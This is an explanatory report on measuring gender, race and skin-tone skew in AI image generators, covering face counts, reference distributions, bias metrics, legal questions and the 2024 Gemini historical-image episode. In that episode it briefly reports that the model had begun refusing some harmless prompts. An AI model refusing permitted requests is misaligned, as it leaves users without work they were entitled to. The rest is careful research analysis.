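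The versions differed most on jobs in the second group, where the male share fell from 65.5 percent for SDXL to 45.2 percent for version 3 Medium. Men made up 76 to 83 percent of the teachers in the three older versions and 45 percent in the newest. DeepFace may recognise women better in newer images, which would explain part of this fall.

White people made up 59.1 percent of the images, Black people 9.7 percent, Middle Eastern people 8.9 percent and Indian people 0.7 percent. The White share rose from 56.7 percent in the oldest version to 62.0 percent in the newest. DeepFace could produce a 5-point rise by sorting faces slightly differently between White, Latino and Middle Eastern, and the hand check can't rule this out because it covered only gender. The White share was lowest for social workers, at 46.8 percent, and highest for judges, at 68.8 percent. All these White shares are far below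 the 96 percent in Balestri's audit, which used the same classifier, so the difference comes mainly from the generators or the prompts.

Gupta and Brown ran a small extra test on OpenAI's GPT-image-1, with 20 images for each of five jobs. They report that 68.5 percent of the people were men, which is impossible with 100 images. Their figures for the five jobs average 70 percent, compared with about 84 percent for the Stable Diffusion versions. This suggests a smaller skew, but there are too few images to establish its size.

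Mucher and colleagues also asked for people from particular places and with particular surnames. They used 50 prompts each for jobs, places and surnames, and generated 100 images per prompt. They chose the jobs, places and surnames in which each racial group was most common, so that many prompts could produce images of people who weren't White. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels for each prompt's images with US census figures.

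The average total variation distance was 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Imagen 4 Fast and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. With 100 images per prompt, a generator that matched the census would still score about 0.06 by chance. All three models scored well above that. The difference between the first two is too small to rank them.

Imagen 4 Fast had the largest shortage of Black people. Their share of its images never reached the census share for any prompt where the census share was above 5 percent. Even if Gemini recognised only half of the Black faces, Black people would make up just 2.3 percent of the model's images. For "a person from Baltimore", the model greatly overrepresented White people. All three models did much better on surnames with a clear national origin. "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim" all scored below 0.1.

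Gemini tends to label some White-looking faces Hispanic, which lowers the White count and raises the Hispanic count. This error can't explain why Imagen drew too many White people for the job prompts, or why Stable Diffusion drew too few Hispanic people. But it could explain some of the excess of Hispanic people that Imagen drew for place names, and some of Stable Diffusion's shortage of White people.

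Stable Diffusion drew too many Asian people for prompts such as "a CEO" and too few for "a nail technician". It also gave the people Gemini labelled Black much darker skin than Flux Schnell or Imagen did. On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, their skin averaged 31.5 in Stable Diffusion's images, 48.0 in Flux Schnell's and 50.1 in Imagen's. Two generators could therefore have equal shares of Black people but show them with quite different skin tones.

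Mentioning a person's class in a prompt can also change the skin tone in the image. In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) asked three commercial generators for ID photographs of people in 210 occupations, described as coming from either a high-income or a low-income family. GPT-5 mini, which had matched reference skin tones better than the other models they tried, rated the faces in the 2,515 usable portraits on a ten-point scale. The high-income prompts consistently produced lighter skin, and the effect was stronger for the OpenAI and Google generators than for xAI's Grok 2.

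Random rating errors would not produce this pattern, but a biased rater might. GPT-5 mini rated the skin from the whole portrait, so shabby clothes or dim light could have influenced its ratings. Prompts specifying a plain background, a neutral expression and no make-up reduced the effect only modestly. Measuring colour from the skin pixels alone, as Mucher and colleagues did, would remove the influence of clothes but not of light.

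### Figures from the developers

Developers can count faces in the output of the full product, which reflects any hidden changes to the prompt. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports such a count for 4o image generation, ChatGPT's image generator at the time, and for the older DALL-E 3. The prompts left out demographic details and asked for either individuals, such as "a doctor", or groups, such as three construction workers. The table gives percentages.

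| | Men | White | Black | East Asian | Light skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, individuals | 86 | 90 | 0 | 7 | 90 |
| 4o, individuals | 79 | 67 | 19 | 2 | 59 |
| DALL-E 3, groups | 61 | 81 | 3 | 13 | 88 |
| 4o, groups | 56 | 64 | 21 | 4 | 62 |

The addendum does not name the classifier, but its section on race cites FairFace and uses the same seven categories, so the classifier was probably FairFace. Labelling error could not plausibly explain the rise in the Black share from 0 to 19 percent, and the share of lighter skin tones fell at the same time. Error could more easily affect the smaller changes, such as the rise in the Latino share among individuals from 1 to 5 percent.

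Both generators came much closer to an even gender split in images of groups than in images of individuals. An audit that uses only portraits would therefore find a higher share of men than these generators produce in scenes with several people.

OpenAI considers two other measures more useful than these shares. One is the entropy of the output, which runs from 0 when everyone belongs to one group to 1 when all groups are equally common. The other is the share of prompts that produced more than one gender, or more than one race, in 20 attempts. For individuals, the second measure was higher with the newer generator, rising from 35 to 46 percent for gender and from 52 to 85 percent for race. The newer generator still drew only one gender for more than half of the prompts.

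This measure is very sensitive to labelling error, because one wrong label among 20 makes a uniform set look mixed. Suppose every prompt really produced only one gender. A classifier that mislabelled 2.1 percent of the faces would make 35 percent of the prompts look mixed, and one that mislabelled 3.0 percent would make 46 percent look mixed. A rise of 0.9 percentage points in the error rate could therefore produce the whole improvement for gender. For race, the error rate would have to rise from 3.6 to 9 percent, which is also possible for a race classifier. The measure also depends on the number of images per prompt. A prompt that produces 95 percent men will look mixed 64 percent of the time with 20 images and over 99 percent of the time with 100. The plain shares are better evidence that the newer generator is more varied.

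Two of these counts include DALL-E 3. White people made up 90 percent of those it drew in OpenAI's test of individuals and 60 percent in *The Face of Persuasion*. Combining the White, Latino and Middle Eastern categories raises the shares to 93 and 76 percent, which narrows the gap from 30 percentage points to 17. The remaining gap is probably because OpenAI's test requested individuals, such as a doctor, while the other requested advertisements.

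The gap between OpenAI's two newer generators is larger still. In OpenAI's own test, 19 percent of the individuals that 4o drew were Black, while Balestri found 2.4 percent for GPT Image 1.5. DeepFace would have to miss seven of every eight Black people for its errors to explain the gap. The later model might produce less diverse images, but Balestri also used less detailed prompts and a developer interface instead of ChatGPT, where the chat model may have added details to the prompts. Running the same prompts on both models through the same interface would show whether the models themselves differ. OpenAI's addendum gives only a few examples of its prompts, so an outside team could not repeat the original test exactly.

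OpenAI's more recent system cards, for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (*System Card*, 2026) and Images 2.5 (September 2026), report how well the company's safeguards block prohibited pictures, such as sexual or violent ones, but they don't give the gender, race or skin tone of the people in ordinary pictures. They therefore don't show whether the change between DALL-E 3 and 4o has continued, stopped or reversed in the newer models.

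Google DeepMind lists "representation" among the subjects it evaluates for Gemini 3 Pro Image. The company's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* model card refers more generally to "a range of evaluations and red teaming activities" (red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Neither statement gives a result that an outside count could check.

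## What should the counted shares be compared with?

A face count gives each group's share of the faces, but identifying a skew requires comparing those shares with a reference distribution. In a Bloomberg test cited by Lyu and colleagues, women made up about 3 percent of the people Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew for "judge". That is about 47 points below an even split and 31 points below women's 34 percent share of US judges, so women are underrepresented by either reference. When a share is less extreme, the choice of reference can determine whether a group counts as overrepresented or underrepresented.

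### One count and six references

Suppose an auditor generates 1,000 images of "a software developer", each showing one person, and labels everyone correctly. The table compares the result with six possible references, in percentages. The last column gives the total variation distance for race. The figures are invented, but the census and world rows are close to the real shares. "Asian" includes Indian people.

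| | Women | White | Black | Asian | Other | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 30 | 56 | 6 | 30 | 8 | |
| Equal shares | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.36 |
| US census | 51 | 58 | 12 | 6 | 24 | 0.24 |
| World population | 50 | 11 | 17 | 54 | 18 | 0.45 |
| US software developers | 20 | 53 | 6 | 35 | 6 | 0.05 |
| Intended audience (one city's schools) | 50 | 20 | 45 | 5 | 30 | 0.61 |
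| Training images of software developers | 35 | 62 | 6 | 24 | 8 | 0.06 |

The counted share of women is 20 percentage points below an even split but 10 points above their share of the profession. The counted share of Asian people is five times their share in the US census and a little over half their share of the world population. If people could choose the reference after seeing the count, the generator's developer could correctly report a distance of 0.05 and a critic could correctly report 0.61.

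Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, propose declaring the target before generating any images, which at least lets anyone who disagrees with the target see what it was. Users of their system can choose equal shares, national or world statistics, or a target of their own. For a target based on statistics, a language model looks up the figures, cites its sources and estimates its confidence. It then rewrites the prompt for each group, as in "a doctor who is Asian", and the system generates images in the target proportions.

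Nizam and Davis's evaluation also shows why the reference and the count need the same categories. The statistical targets were for race, but they measured skin tone in the images because they consider race impossible to infer reliably from looks. They could therefore calculate the distance from the target only when the target was a set of skin tones.

### The case for and against each reference

An even split is the usual choice for gender. Luna and colleagues catalogue 28 methods that predict the gender of generated people, of which only four compare the result with real-world shares. Most of the others compare women with men or with an even split. An even split needs no outside statistics and doesn't treat past exclusion as a standard. For race, however, equal shares depend on how many categories the classifier has. The target for White people is 25 percent with four groups and 14 percent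 with FairFace's seven. Splitting one Asian category into East and Southeast Asian, which turns six groups into seven, raises the combined Asian target from 17 to 29 percent.

A national census is a suitable comparison for a product or campaign aimed at one country, and its figures are public. But people identify themselves in a census, whereas a face count classifies them by how they look. The choice of country can also change how generators rank. Of the three generators that Mucher and colleagues tested, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from the US census, but they note that its many Asian faces bring it closer to a global distribution.

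The world population seems a natural reference for a generator used worldwide, but no global statistics on race exist. Wei and colleagues built their own from United Nations population figures by assigning whole regions to racial groups, with some national census data for countries such as the United States. They counted Europe and Northern America as White, sub-Saharan Africa as Black, East and Southeast Asia as Asian, and everyone else, including people in India, Latin America and the Caribbean, as "Others". A Black Jamaican therefore counts as "Others", but FairFace would probably label a picture of that person Black. The resulting White share of about 11 percent is a rough estimate, but no plausible correction would bring it near the 80 percent or more that three of the eight models produced.

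The expected share for a combination of attributes also depends on how those attributes are related. Wei and colleagues multiplied the world shares of people under 40 (62.7 percent), women (49.7 percent) and Black people (16.9 percent) to get an expected 5.27 percent for young Black women. This treats age and race as unrelated, but sub-Saharan Africa has a much younger population than the rest of the world. If 80 percent of Black people were under 40, the expected share would be 6.7 percent. Wan2.1 was the only model above 5.27 percent, and its share of 6.4 percent would also be too low by the revised figure.

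For prompts that name a job, comparing the counted shares with the workforce in that job shows whether a generator exaggerates existing differences. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Naik and Nushi in which the images came within 5 percentage points of US workforce figures for only 8 of 43 occupations. With only 100 images per job, a generator whose underlying rate exactly matched a half-female profession would still miss that 5-point band 27 percent of the time by chance. Workforce figures don't exist for prompts such as "a kind person".

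The main objection to workforce figures is that a generator can match them and still reproduce the exclusion that shaped them. Mucher and colleagues open with a schoolgirl who asks an image generator for a picture of a lawyer six times and sees only White men. Five percent of US lawyers are Black, so a generator that matched the profession's racial mix would still produce no Black lawyers in 74 percent of six-image sets. Mucher and colleagues decline to say whether models should reflect the present profession or a more equal future one.

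The intended audience is the obvious comparison for an advertisement or a school's teaching materials. It works less well for a general-purpose image generator, which has no single audience. A brand that has always sold to White people could also cite its customers to justify showing no one else.

### Does a generator amplify its training data?

Comparing the generated shares with the shares in the training images helps locate the source of a skew. If they match, the shares aren't necessarily fair, but changing the training data might fix the skew. If they don't match, something in the model or its settings is adding to it.

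Until recently, researchers could make this comparison only for small subsets of the data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly everyone in a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, which developers have used to train image models. A detector found the people, and three general-purpose models labelled a sample of them. The team trained classifiers on the labels that all three models agreed on, then ran the classifiers on the whole set. Removing people who appeared too small to judge left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images.

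About 42 percent of the people were men, 35 percent were women, and the rest had no clear label. For race, about 28 percent were White, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group, and over half were unclear. Excluding the unclear cases raises the White share to at least 56 percent. Neither estimate of the White share is obviously right, because people whose race is hard to judge may differ from the others. Better software would not settle the question, because two human annotators agreed with each other on race (kappa 0.654) barely more than they agreed with the classifier (0.638).

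Overall shares are also the wrong reference for a single prompt. Among images whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, Middle Eastern people appeared at three times their usual rate. Girrbach and colleagues therefore measured the female share for each of several thousand words for roles and traits. They generated 100 images per word with two early versions of Stable Diffusion, which were trained on a larger collection of the same kind. The female share in the data explained 63 to 64 percent of the variation in the female share of the output. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of these words appeared with images of people who weren't White.

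This strong relationship doesn't rule out amplification. Suppose women made up 30, 50 and 70 percent of the people in three jobs in the training images, and 10, 50 and 90 percent in the generated ones. The training shares would predict the generated shares perfectly, even though the generator had doubled every deviation from an even split.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested whether Stable Diffusion amplifies the gender skew in its training images. For each of 62 occupations, they compared 500 training images whose captions named the job with images the model generated from four short prompts. They defined amplification as how much further the female share was from 50 percent in the generated images than in the training images. It averaged 12.6 percentage points. But differences between captions and prompts affect this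 figure. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job, while a neutral prompt never mentions it. For example, captions mentioned gender for 68 percent of female mechanics but only 30 percent of male ones.

The average fell as Seshadri and colleagues made the captions and prompts more alike.

| Comparison | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the job | 12.6 |
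| Captions without gender words | 8.7 |
| Captions worded most like the prompt | 6.8 |
| Captions worded most like the prompt, without gender words | 4.4 |
| Captions themselves used as prompts | 0.7 |

The last figure is low partly because many captions state the person's gender, and the generator followed such captions 98 percent of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.1 points. The confidence-filtered version of CLIP that classified both sets of images later did badly in the test by Lyu and colleagues. Using it on both sets should cancel some of its error, but perhaps not all.

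In Seshadri and colleagues' example, women made up 25 percent of the engineers in the training images, but only 10 percent where the caption left out gender. They also made up 10 percent of the generated engineers. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that the model mostly reproduced what it had learned for captions that leave out gender. This explains the mechanism well, but a user who types "engineer" still sees a smaller share of women than the training images contain, so the right comparison remains in dispute. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) had earlier found mixed results too, with a smaller gender skew in the generated images than in the data for designers and about the same skew for coaches.

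Whether a generator amplifies the skew in its training data can even depend on settings chosen after training. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained generators on data with a known skew, such as faces in which nearly all the young people were women. They then varied the guidance scale, which controls how strictly the generator follows the prompt or category. The output was less skewed than the data at low values and more skewed at high values. They also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of a lawyer, varying the number of steps it takes to turn noise into a picture. The male share ranged from 94.9 to 98.7 percent, so the share of women varied about fourfold. Auditors who claim that a model amplifies skew should report these settings and test the defaults, since most users never change them.

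### Turning the difference into a number

The simplest measure is each group's counted share minus its reference share, pᵢ − qᵢ. It shows which groups are over- or underrepresented relative to the reference, but it gives a separate number for each group. Other measures combine these into a single figure.

Total variation distance is the share of images that would have to change group for the count to match the reference. It is easy to interpret, but a small group can disappear from the images without affecting it much. If the 6 percent of software developers who are Black in the invented count were White instead, the distance from the profession's shares would rise only from 0.05 to 0.11. Nizam and Davis add up the squared differences instead, which gives small differences even less weight.

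Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ), compares shares as ratios, so it responds strongly when a group nearly disappears and becomes infinite when a group in the reference never appears in the count. FairFace classified none of the faces in SANA's 1,000 neutral portraits as Black, so the divergence from the world population is infinite. Researchers can replace the zero with a small number, but the result then depends on the number they choose. With a Black reference share of 16.9 percent, replacing the zero with 0.1 percent adds 0.87 to the divergence, while 0.0001 percent adds 2.03. Swapping the count and the reference also changes the result. Wei and colleagues therefore also report total variation distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and is always finite.

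Lyu and colleagues used a bias score based on the absolute difference between the shares of men and women, which makes an even split the reference. For a single prompt, the score is twice the total variation distance from that split. Its main fault is that chance can only raise the score of a generator that is equally likely to show a man or a woman. With 20 images per prompt, such a generator scores 0.18 on average instead of 0. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because the average converges on 0.18.

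Total variation distance has the same fault, and the fault gets worse with more groups. The table shows the average result for a generator that matches an equal-shares reference exactly.

| Images per prompt | Bias score, gender | Distance, gender | Distance, four racial groups | Distance, seven racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
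| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A distance of 0.20 for race could therefore be due to chance in one audit and show a clear skew in another. Lyu and colleagues found human-labelled scores of 0.63 to 0.75, which are far too high to be due to chance. For scores closer to the values in the table, an auditor can simulate a generator that matches the reference, using the same number of images per prompt, and report the simulated score next to the real one.

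For gender, an exact correction is also available if the auditor squares the difference. With n images and a difference of D between the numbers of men and women, (D² − n) / (n(n − 1)) equals, on average, the square of the true score. Twelve men and eight women give (16 − 20) / 380, or about −0.01. A single prompt's true squared skew cannot be negative, but the negative and positive values cancel in the average when the generator produces men and women equally often.

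### When Gemini applied diversity to history

A company that pursues diversity without regard to the prompt can produce historically inaccurate images, as Google did with Gemini in February 2024. Three weeks after Google added image generation to the app, users began posting historical pictures with implausible people in them. The US Founding Fathers appeared as people of colour (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). A request for a German soldier from 1943 produced Black, Asian and Indigenous people in Nazi uniforms (Engadget, 2024, *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*). Google suspended the app's ability to generate images of people within about a day.

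Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also begun refusing some harmless prompts. In a note to staff reported by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing before launches. In August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that images of people would return, at first for paying users, after work that included improving its evaluation sets.

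The public evidence is mostly screenshots, which show that the failures happened but not how often. Still, they reveal a weakness in any audit with a single target. If an auditor had used only neutral prompts and a target of equal shares, Gemini's tuning could have received an excellent score. Adding historical prompts with the same target would have made the audit worse, because an accurate picture of the Founding Fathers gets the maximum gender bias score of 1.

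Raghavan's explanation suggests using different references for different prompts. Someone who asks for a person walking a dog may want a range of people, so a population share is a sensible reference. If the prompt is "a white veterinarian with a dog", the user has specified the race, and every image should match. For a historical prompt, the reference should come from the historical record. Many prompts fall in between, such as "a doctor in the 1950s", and an auditor has to decide how to treat these prompts before seeing the images.

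### Measuring a skew and requiring a balance

US law also affects who can require images to match a reference. In a 2023 case about Harvard admissions, the Supreme Court held that racial balancing, adjusting numbers to mirror the population, is "patently unconstitutional". Mucher and colleagues warn that a public school or agency could face this objection if it required an image generator to meet racial targets. The company that makes the generator might also argue that the government was forcing it to express a message.

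They argue that measuring is different because the Court objected to classifying people by race to distribute benefits or burdens, whereas investigators have long classified people by race to detect discrimination. Courts accept such tests in housing and employment, and New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. On the speech question, they contrast two cases. One court ruled against a California requirement that companies assess whether their content might harm children, while another declined to block a Texas requirement that platforms disclose how their algorithms work. A published face count seems closer to the Texas disclosures, because it reports a fact about the output and leaves the judgement to the reader.

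The argument may be stronger for generated images than for the older tests, because the auditor isn't classifying real people. It weakens if a school district rejects every generator above a certain distance from the census, because the census then becomes a target. Mucher and colleagues say only that audits for public purchasing are "arguably" permitted, and they don't recommend the census as a goal.

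Luna and colleagues propose choosing measures according to how people will use the images and what harm could follow. They take their risk levels from the European Union's AI Act and, for example, class police forensic images as high-risk, images for public communication in media and health as limited-risk, and educational and creative images as minimal-risk. They list five kinds of harm: skewed visibility, stereotyping, degrading portrayals, worse service for one group, and effects on decisions or opportunities. An auditor states which of these harms a particular use might cause, then picks measures that could detect them.

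This approach can show that a population share is the wrong reference. If police generate a suspect's face from a witness's description, the important test is whether the picture fits the description equally well for women and men. For a health campaign, comparing the count with the intended audience is much more useful.

The risk levels are a less reliable guide to how much testing a use needs. Luna and colleagues suggest lighter checks for educational images, but Mucher and colleagues worry most about that use because children form ideas about race early. The Act's categories reflect legal obligations, which don't necessarily match how much a skewed set of pictures influences viewers. A school choosing a generator could reasonably ask for a count on the prompts its pupils are likely to type, whatever the legal risk level.

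## What does a face count leave out, and what can supplement it?

A face count reduces each person to one or two labels, and critics dispute even those. It can't record anyone who fits none of its categories, and it gives the same result whether the women in a set of pictures are chairing meetings or lying on sofas. Researchers can fill some of these gaps by measuring skin tone, grouping faces without labels, measuring how alike the faces are, or paying people to look at the pictures. These methods have their own errors, and several still depend on software to find the face.

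### Objections to the labels

Gender depends partly on how people identify, so software can only guess it from a photograph. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reviewed research on automatic gender recognition to find out how the field understood gender. The review covered 58 papers, according to Biometric Update's *Researcher says facial recognition models perpetuate discrimination against trans people*. More than 90 percent treated gender as binary, and more than 70 percent treated it as unchangeable. Of the papers specifically about gender, more than 80 percent treated it as purely physiological.

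Keyes worried mainly about the harm to transgender people if companies deployed such software, for example to control access to buildings. Counting faces in advertisements doesn't restrict anyone's access, but a classifier with two labels counts every non-binary person as a woman or a man, so their measured share is zero however many appear in the pictures. The usual corrections for labelling error can't recover that share, because a confusion matrix with two categories has no row for anyone else.

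Race labels also depend on where the researcher lives. The largest group in Brazil's 2022 census, pardo (mixed), has no counterpart among FairFace's seven categories. Mucher and colleagues describe racial categories as products of local history that people perceive differently around the world. They included a "Hispanic" category because it matters politically in the United States. They put Native Americans and Pacific Islanders under "other", partly because general-purpose classifiers are most reliable for Black, Asian and White faces. An audit with these categories could miss a generator's failure to draw any Native Americans.

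Some vendors have accepted part of the objection. Google removed the labels "man" and "woman" from its Cloud Vision service in 2020, and IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial analysis the same year. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the gender and age estimates in its face service. Two of the four commercial services in the FairFace test have dropped gender labels, so researchers can no longer repeat a count that relied on those labels.

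European law restricts race labels more than gender labels. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to sort individual people by race and several other traits, but gender is not among them. The Act exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired image sets. The exemption probably covers a tally of real advertisements, though a database of each named model's inferred race would be harder to defend. The ban applies to real people, so it doesn't cover AI-generated faces, except perhaps those that are recognisably a real person's.

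### What viewers see

Researchers can reply that they are measuring what an audience sees, not who the pictured people are. This reply is stronger for generated images because there is no real person to mislabel. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) argues that generated people have no inherent gender or ethnicity, but that viewers still interpret parts of their appearance as social markers.

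Experiments in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* suggest that these markers affect what people believe. American participants looked at six generated pictures of people in one job, such as accountants, and then estimated the percentage of men in that job. Participants who saw six men gave higher estimates than people who saw no pictures, and those who saw three men and three women gave lower ones. Whether the researchers attributed the pictures to AI or to an artist made no significant difference. However, participants had to record each person's perceived gender before giving their estimate, which drew attention to it, and they answered straight away, so ordinary exposure might have a much smaller effect.

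The reply assumes that viewers agree, but the two people who checked labels for Mucher and colleagues often disagreed about which faces were Hispanic. A count that records one answer per face therefore captures how only some viewers see it. The reply justifies counting apparent gender, but it doesn't justify limiting the count to two values, since a viewer may well notice that someone looks androgynous. Human coders could record this if the form had a third option, but software may handle that option badly, as one version of CLIP did in the test by Lyu and colleagues.

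Open descriptions avoid the forced choice. Luccioni and colleagues used one model to caption generated pictures of workers and another to answer the question "What word best describes this person's appearance?" Almost 98 percent of the captions contained a gendered word, compared with 46 percent of the answers. Leaving gender out more often barely changed the gender balance. Where the descriptions did mention gender, both methods put the share of women at about 30 percent, averaged over three generators.

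### Roles and poses

A group can appear often in a generator's output and still appear mostly in stereotyped roles. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* reports that about a third of SDXL's pictures of "a person" showed Black people, well above their share of the US population. But SDXL drew mostly Black people for "cleaner", "security guard", "janitor", "criminal" and "poor". White people were the largest group for "winner", "beautiful" and "intelligent". For "terrorist", the largest group was Middle Eastern, and none of the 10,000 pictures showed a White person. Status doesn't fully explain the pattern, since most of the musicians and firefighters were Black too.

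An auditor can find skews like these with the same method by counting faces separately for each prompt, as long as the prompts include the roles where stereotypes are likely. Poses are harder to audit because they can differ even when the prompt and the face count are the same.

AlDahoul and colleagues found that in real advertisements, women struck nearly all the sensual poses and men struck most of the dominant ones. Women also appeared in 75 percent of the advertisements with a submissive pose. On film posters, women appeared in 99.7 percent of those with a sensual pose and 62.4 percent of those with a submissive one, and men appeared in 93.2 percent of those with a dominant pose.

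To get these figures, the researchers asked GPT-4 Vision how the women in each picture were being portrayed, and asked separately about the men. They then searched the answers for words such as "alluring", "docile" and "commanding". Since the questions named the gender, the model may have described the same pose differently for women and men. Three human coders checked a sample and found the labels 88 percent accurate, but they could also see the person's gender, so they may have had the same bias. Physical descriptions are less open to this problem. Women were more likely than men to be reclining on posters in all 11 languages, and the choice of adjectives probably doesn't explain that difference.

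AlDahoul and colleagues also tested whether portrayal affects viewers. Participants saw eight film posters with actresses in revealing clothes, eight with actresses in non-revealing clothes, or no posters. They then rated their agreement that women in popular media are hired more for their looks than their acting. Agreement was 0.34 points higher on a seven-point scale among people who saw the revealing posters than among those who saw none. The non-revealing posters made no significant difference. Both sets featured actresses, so counting women would not explain the result.

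There is less evidence on sexualised portrayals in generated images. Balestri cites work by Ghosh and Caliskan in which Stable Diffusion sexualised women from non-Western regions. Automated checks for such portrayals can also be biased. Girrbach and colleagues describe a study in which CLIP models associated emotion less with objectified women than with other women, so an auditor who used CLIP to compare how emotional or lively people look could mistake CLIP's bias for the image generator's.

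### Pictures without people

A face count covers at most 22 percent of the advertisements in the Hussain corpus, because the rest don't show a person. It would miss any stereotypes in how those advertisements present their products.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, looked for such stereotypes in generated objects. They asked three generators for pictures of cars, laptops, backpacks, cups and teddy bears. The prompts either said the object was "for" a particular group or specified no customer, and they asked for no people in the picture. The team made 20 pictures per prompt, 2,700 in total, and used GPT-4o to record features such as colour and shape. In 193 cases, all 20 pictures for a group shared the same feature. The table gives some examples.

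| Generator | Request | Feature shared by all 20 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | Car for women | Red |
| Imagen 4 | Car for men | Charcoal grey |
| Imagen 4 | Car for White people | White |
| GPT Image 1 | Teddy bear for Black people | Chocolate brown |
| GPT Image 1 | Cup for elderly people | Sippy cup |

Labelling error is unlikely to explain these examples, since 95 percent of GPT-4o's labels matched a human check. But some of the 193 cases may be trivial. One feature was whether there was text in the background, and a plain product shot would usually have none.

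Choi and colleagues also conclude that the generators' default objects are implicitly designed for middle-aged and White people, because adding those words to the prompt changed the pictures least. The evidence for age is reasonable, with an average divergence from the default of 0.235 for middle-aged people, 0.289 for young adults and 0.328 for elderly people. The evidence for race is weak because the scores were close together, at 0.261 for White people, 0.268 for Asian people and 0.278 for Black people, and with 20 pictures per prompt, chance alone produces sizeable scores. For example, one combination scored 0.175 without differing significantly from the default.

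The prompts named a group, so this test shows what the generators associate with women as customers, not what they draw for an ordinary request. An advertiser who types "a car" might not get the stereotype that "a car for women" would produce.

Skews can also affect the setting around a person. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) reports that gender bias extends to the objects and the rest of the image. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* compares pictures of everyday situations generated with and without a country in the prompt. The pictures generated without a country were least like those for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea. The paper measured similarity with CLIP, so part of the difference could come from how CLIP represents countries that are rare in its training data.

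### Measuring skin tone from pixels

Measuring skin tone avoids racial categories and can reveal differences within a racial group. It can't replace race labels altogether, because a White person and an East Asian person may have the same skin tone.

Mucher and colleagues used software to find the skin in each picture, averaged its colour and converted the result to CIELAB, a colour space designed to match human perception. CIELAB describes a colour with three numbers: L\* for lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, a\* for the range from green to red, and b\* for the range from yellow to blue. Except for very dark colours, lightness is:

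L\* = 116 × (Y / Yₙ)^(1/3) − 16

Y is the luminance of the skin in the picture, and Yₙ is that of a white reference. Y depends on the light falling on a face as well as on the skin. Halving the light on a face with an L\* of 60, with nothing else changed, lowers L\* to 44.

This matters for one of the larger differences in their audit, the gap of nearly 19 points between the people labelled Black in Stable Diffusion's images and those in Imagen's. Lighting alone could produce the whole gap, even with identical skin, if the faces in Stable Diffusion's images had 37 percent as much light on them as those in Imagen's. That would be a big difference in lighting for ID-style portraits on clean backgrounds, so some of the gap probably reflects a real difference in skin tone. An auditor could check by comparing the brightness of the whites of the eyes or pale clothing in the two sets.

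Balestri tried to remove the effect of lighting before measuring skin colour. His software evened out the contrast, treated the brightest background pixels as white, and adjusted the colours of the whole picture accordingly. It then averaged the most common colours in the skin. The colour adjustment should help with an overall colour cast, but it makes the skin too blue if the brightest part of the background is an orange sunset. The lighting on a generated face also doesn't have to match the lighting on the background, as it would in a real scene.

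Balestri matched each result to the Monk scale, which has ten skin tones from lightest to darkest. The table gives the average tone for each prompt.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| "a person" | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| "an individual" | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| "someone" | 3.4 | 4.5 |

He notes that lighting, camera and background can shift apparent skin tone by more than one step on this scale. The gap for "a person" is 1.6 steps, which is fairly convincing after the correction. The gaps for "a human being" and "an individual" are under 0.7 steps, which a consistent difference in lighting style could explain.

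Matching colours to the Monk scale can introduce another error. *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined a method from HEIM, an earlier benchmark for image generators. The method averages the skin pixels and chooses the nearest Monk tone. It assigns many faces to tones 5 and 6 because those tones cover a large part of the colour range. On generated faces that people had rated, its precision was 0.36 and its recall 0.43, even with labels one step off counted as correct. Random guessing would be within one step 28 percent of the time if all ten tones were equally common. Balestri measured distances in CIELAB instead of the RGB values that HEIM used, which may reduce the problem.

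Jin and colleagues trained a classifier that scored 0.90 on both measures. The comparison favours it because its training data and the test used the same set of human ratings. More importantly, it uses face shape as well as skin colour, and it learned about face shape from generated pictures of six ancestry groups, such as "European" and "African". If it rates two faces with identical skin differently because one has features it associates with African ancestry, its ratings depend partly on race, which the measure was meant to avoid.

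### Grouping faces without labels

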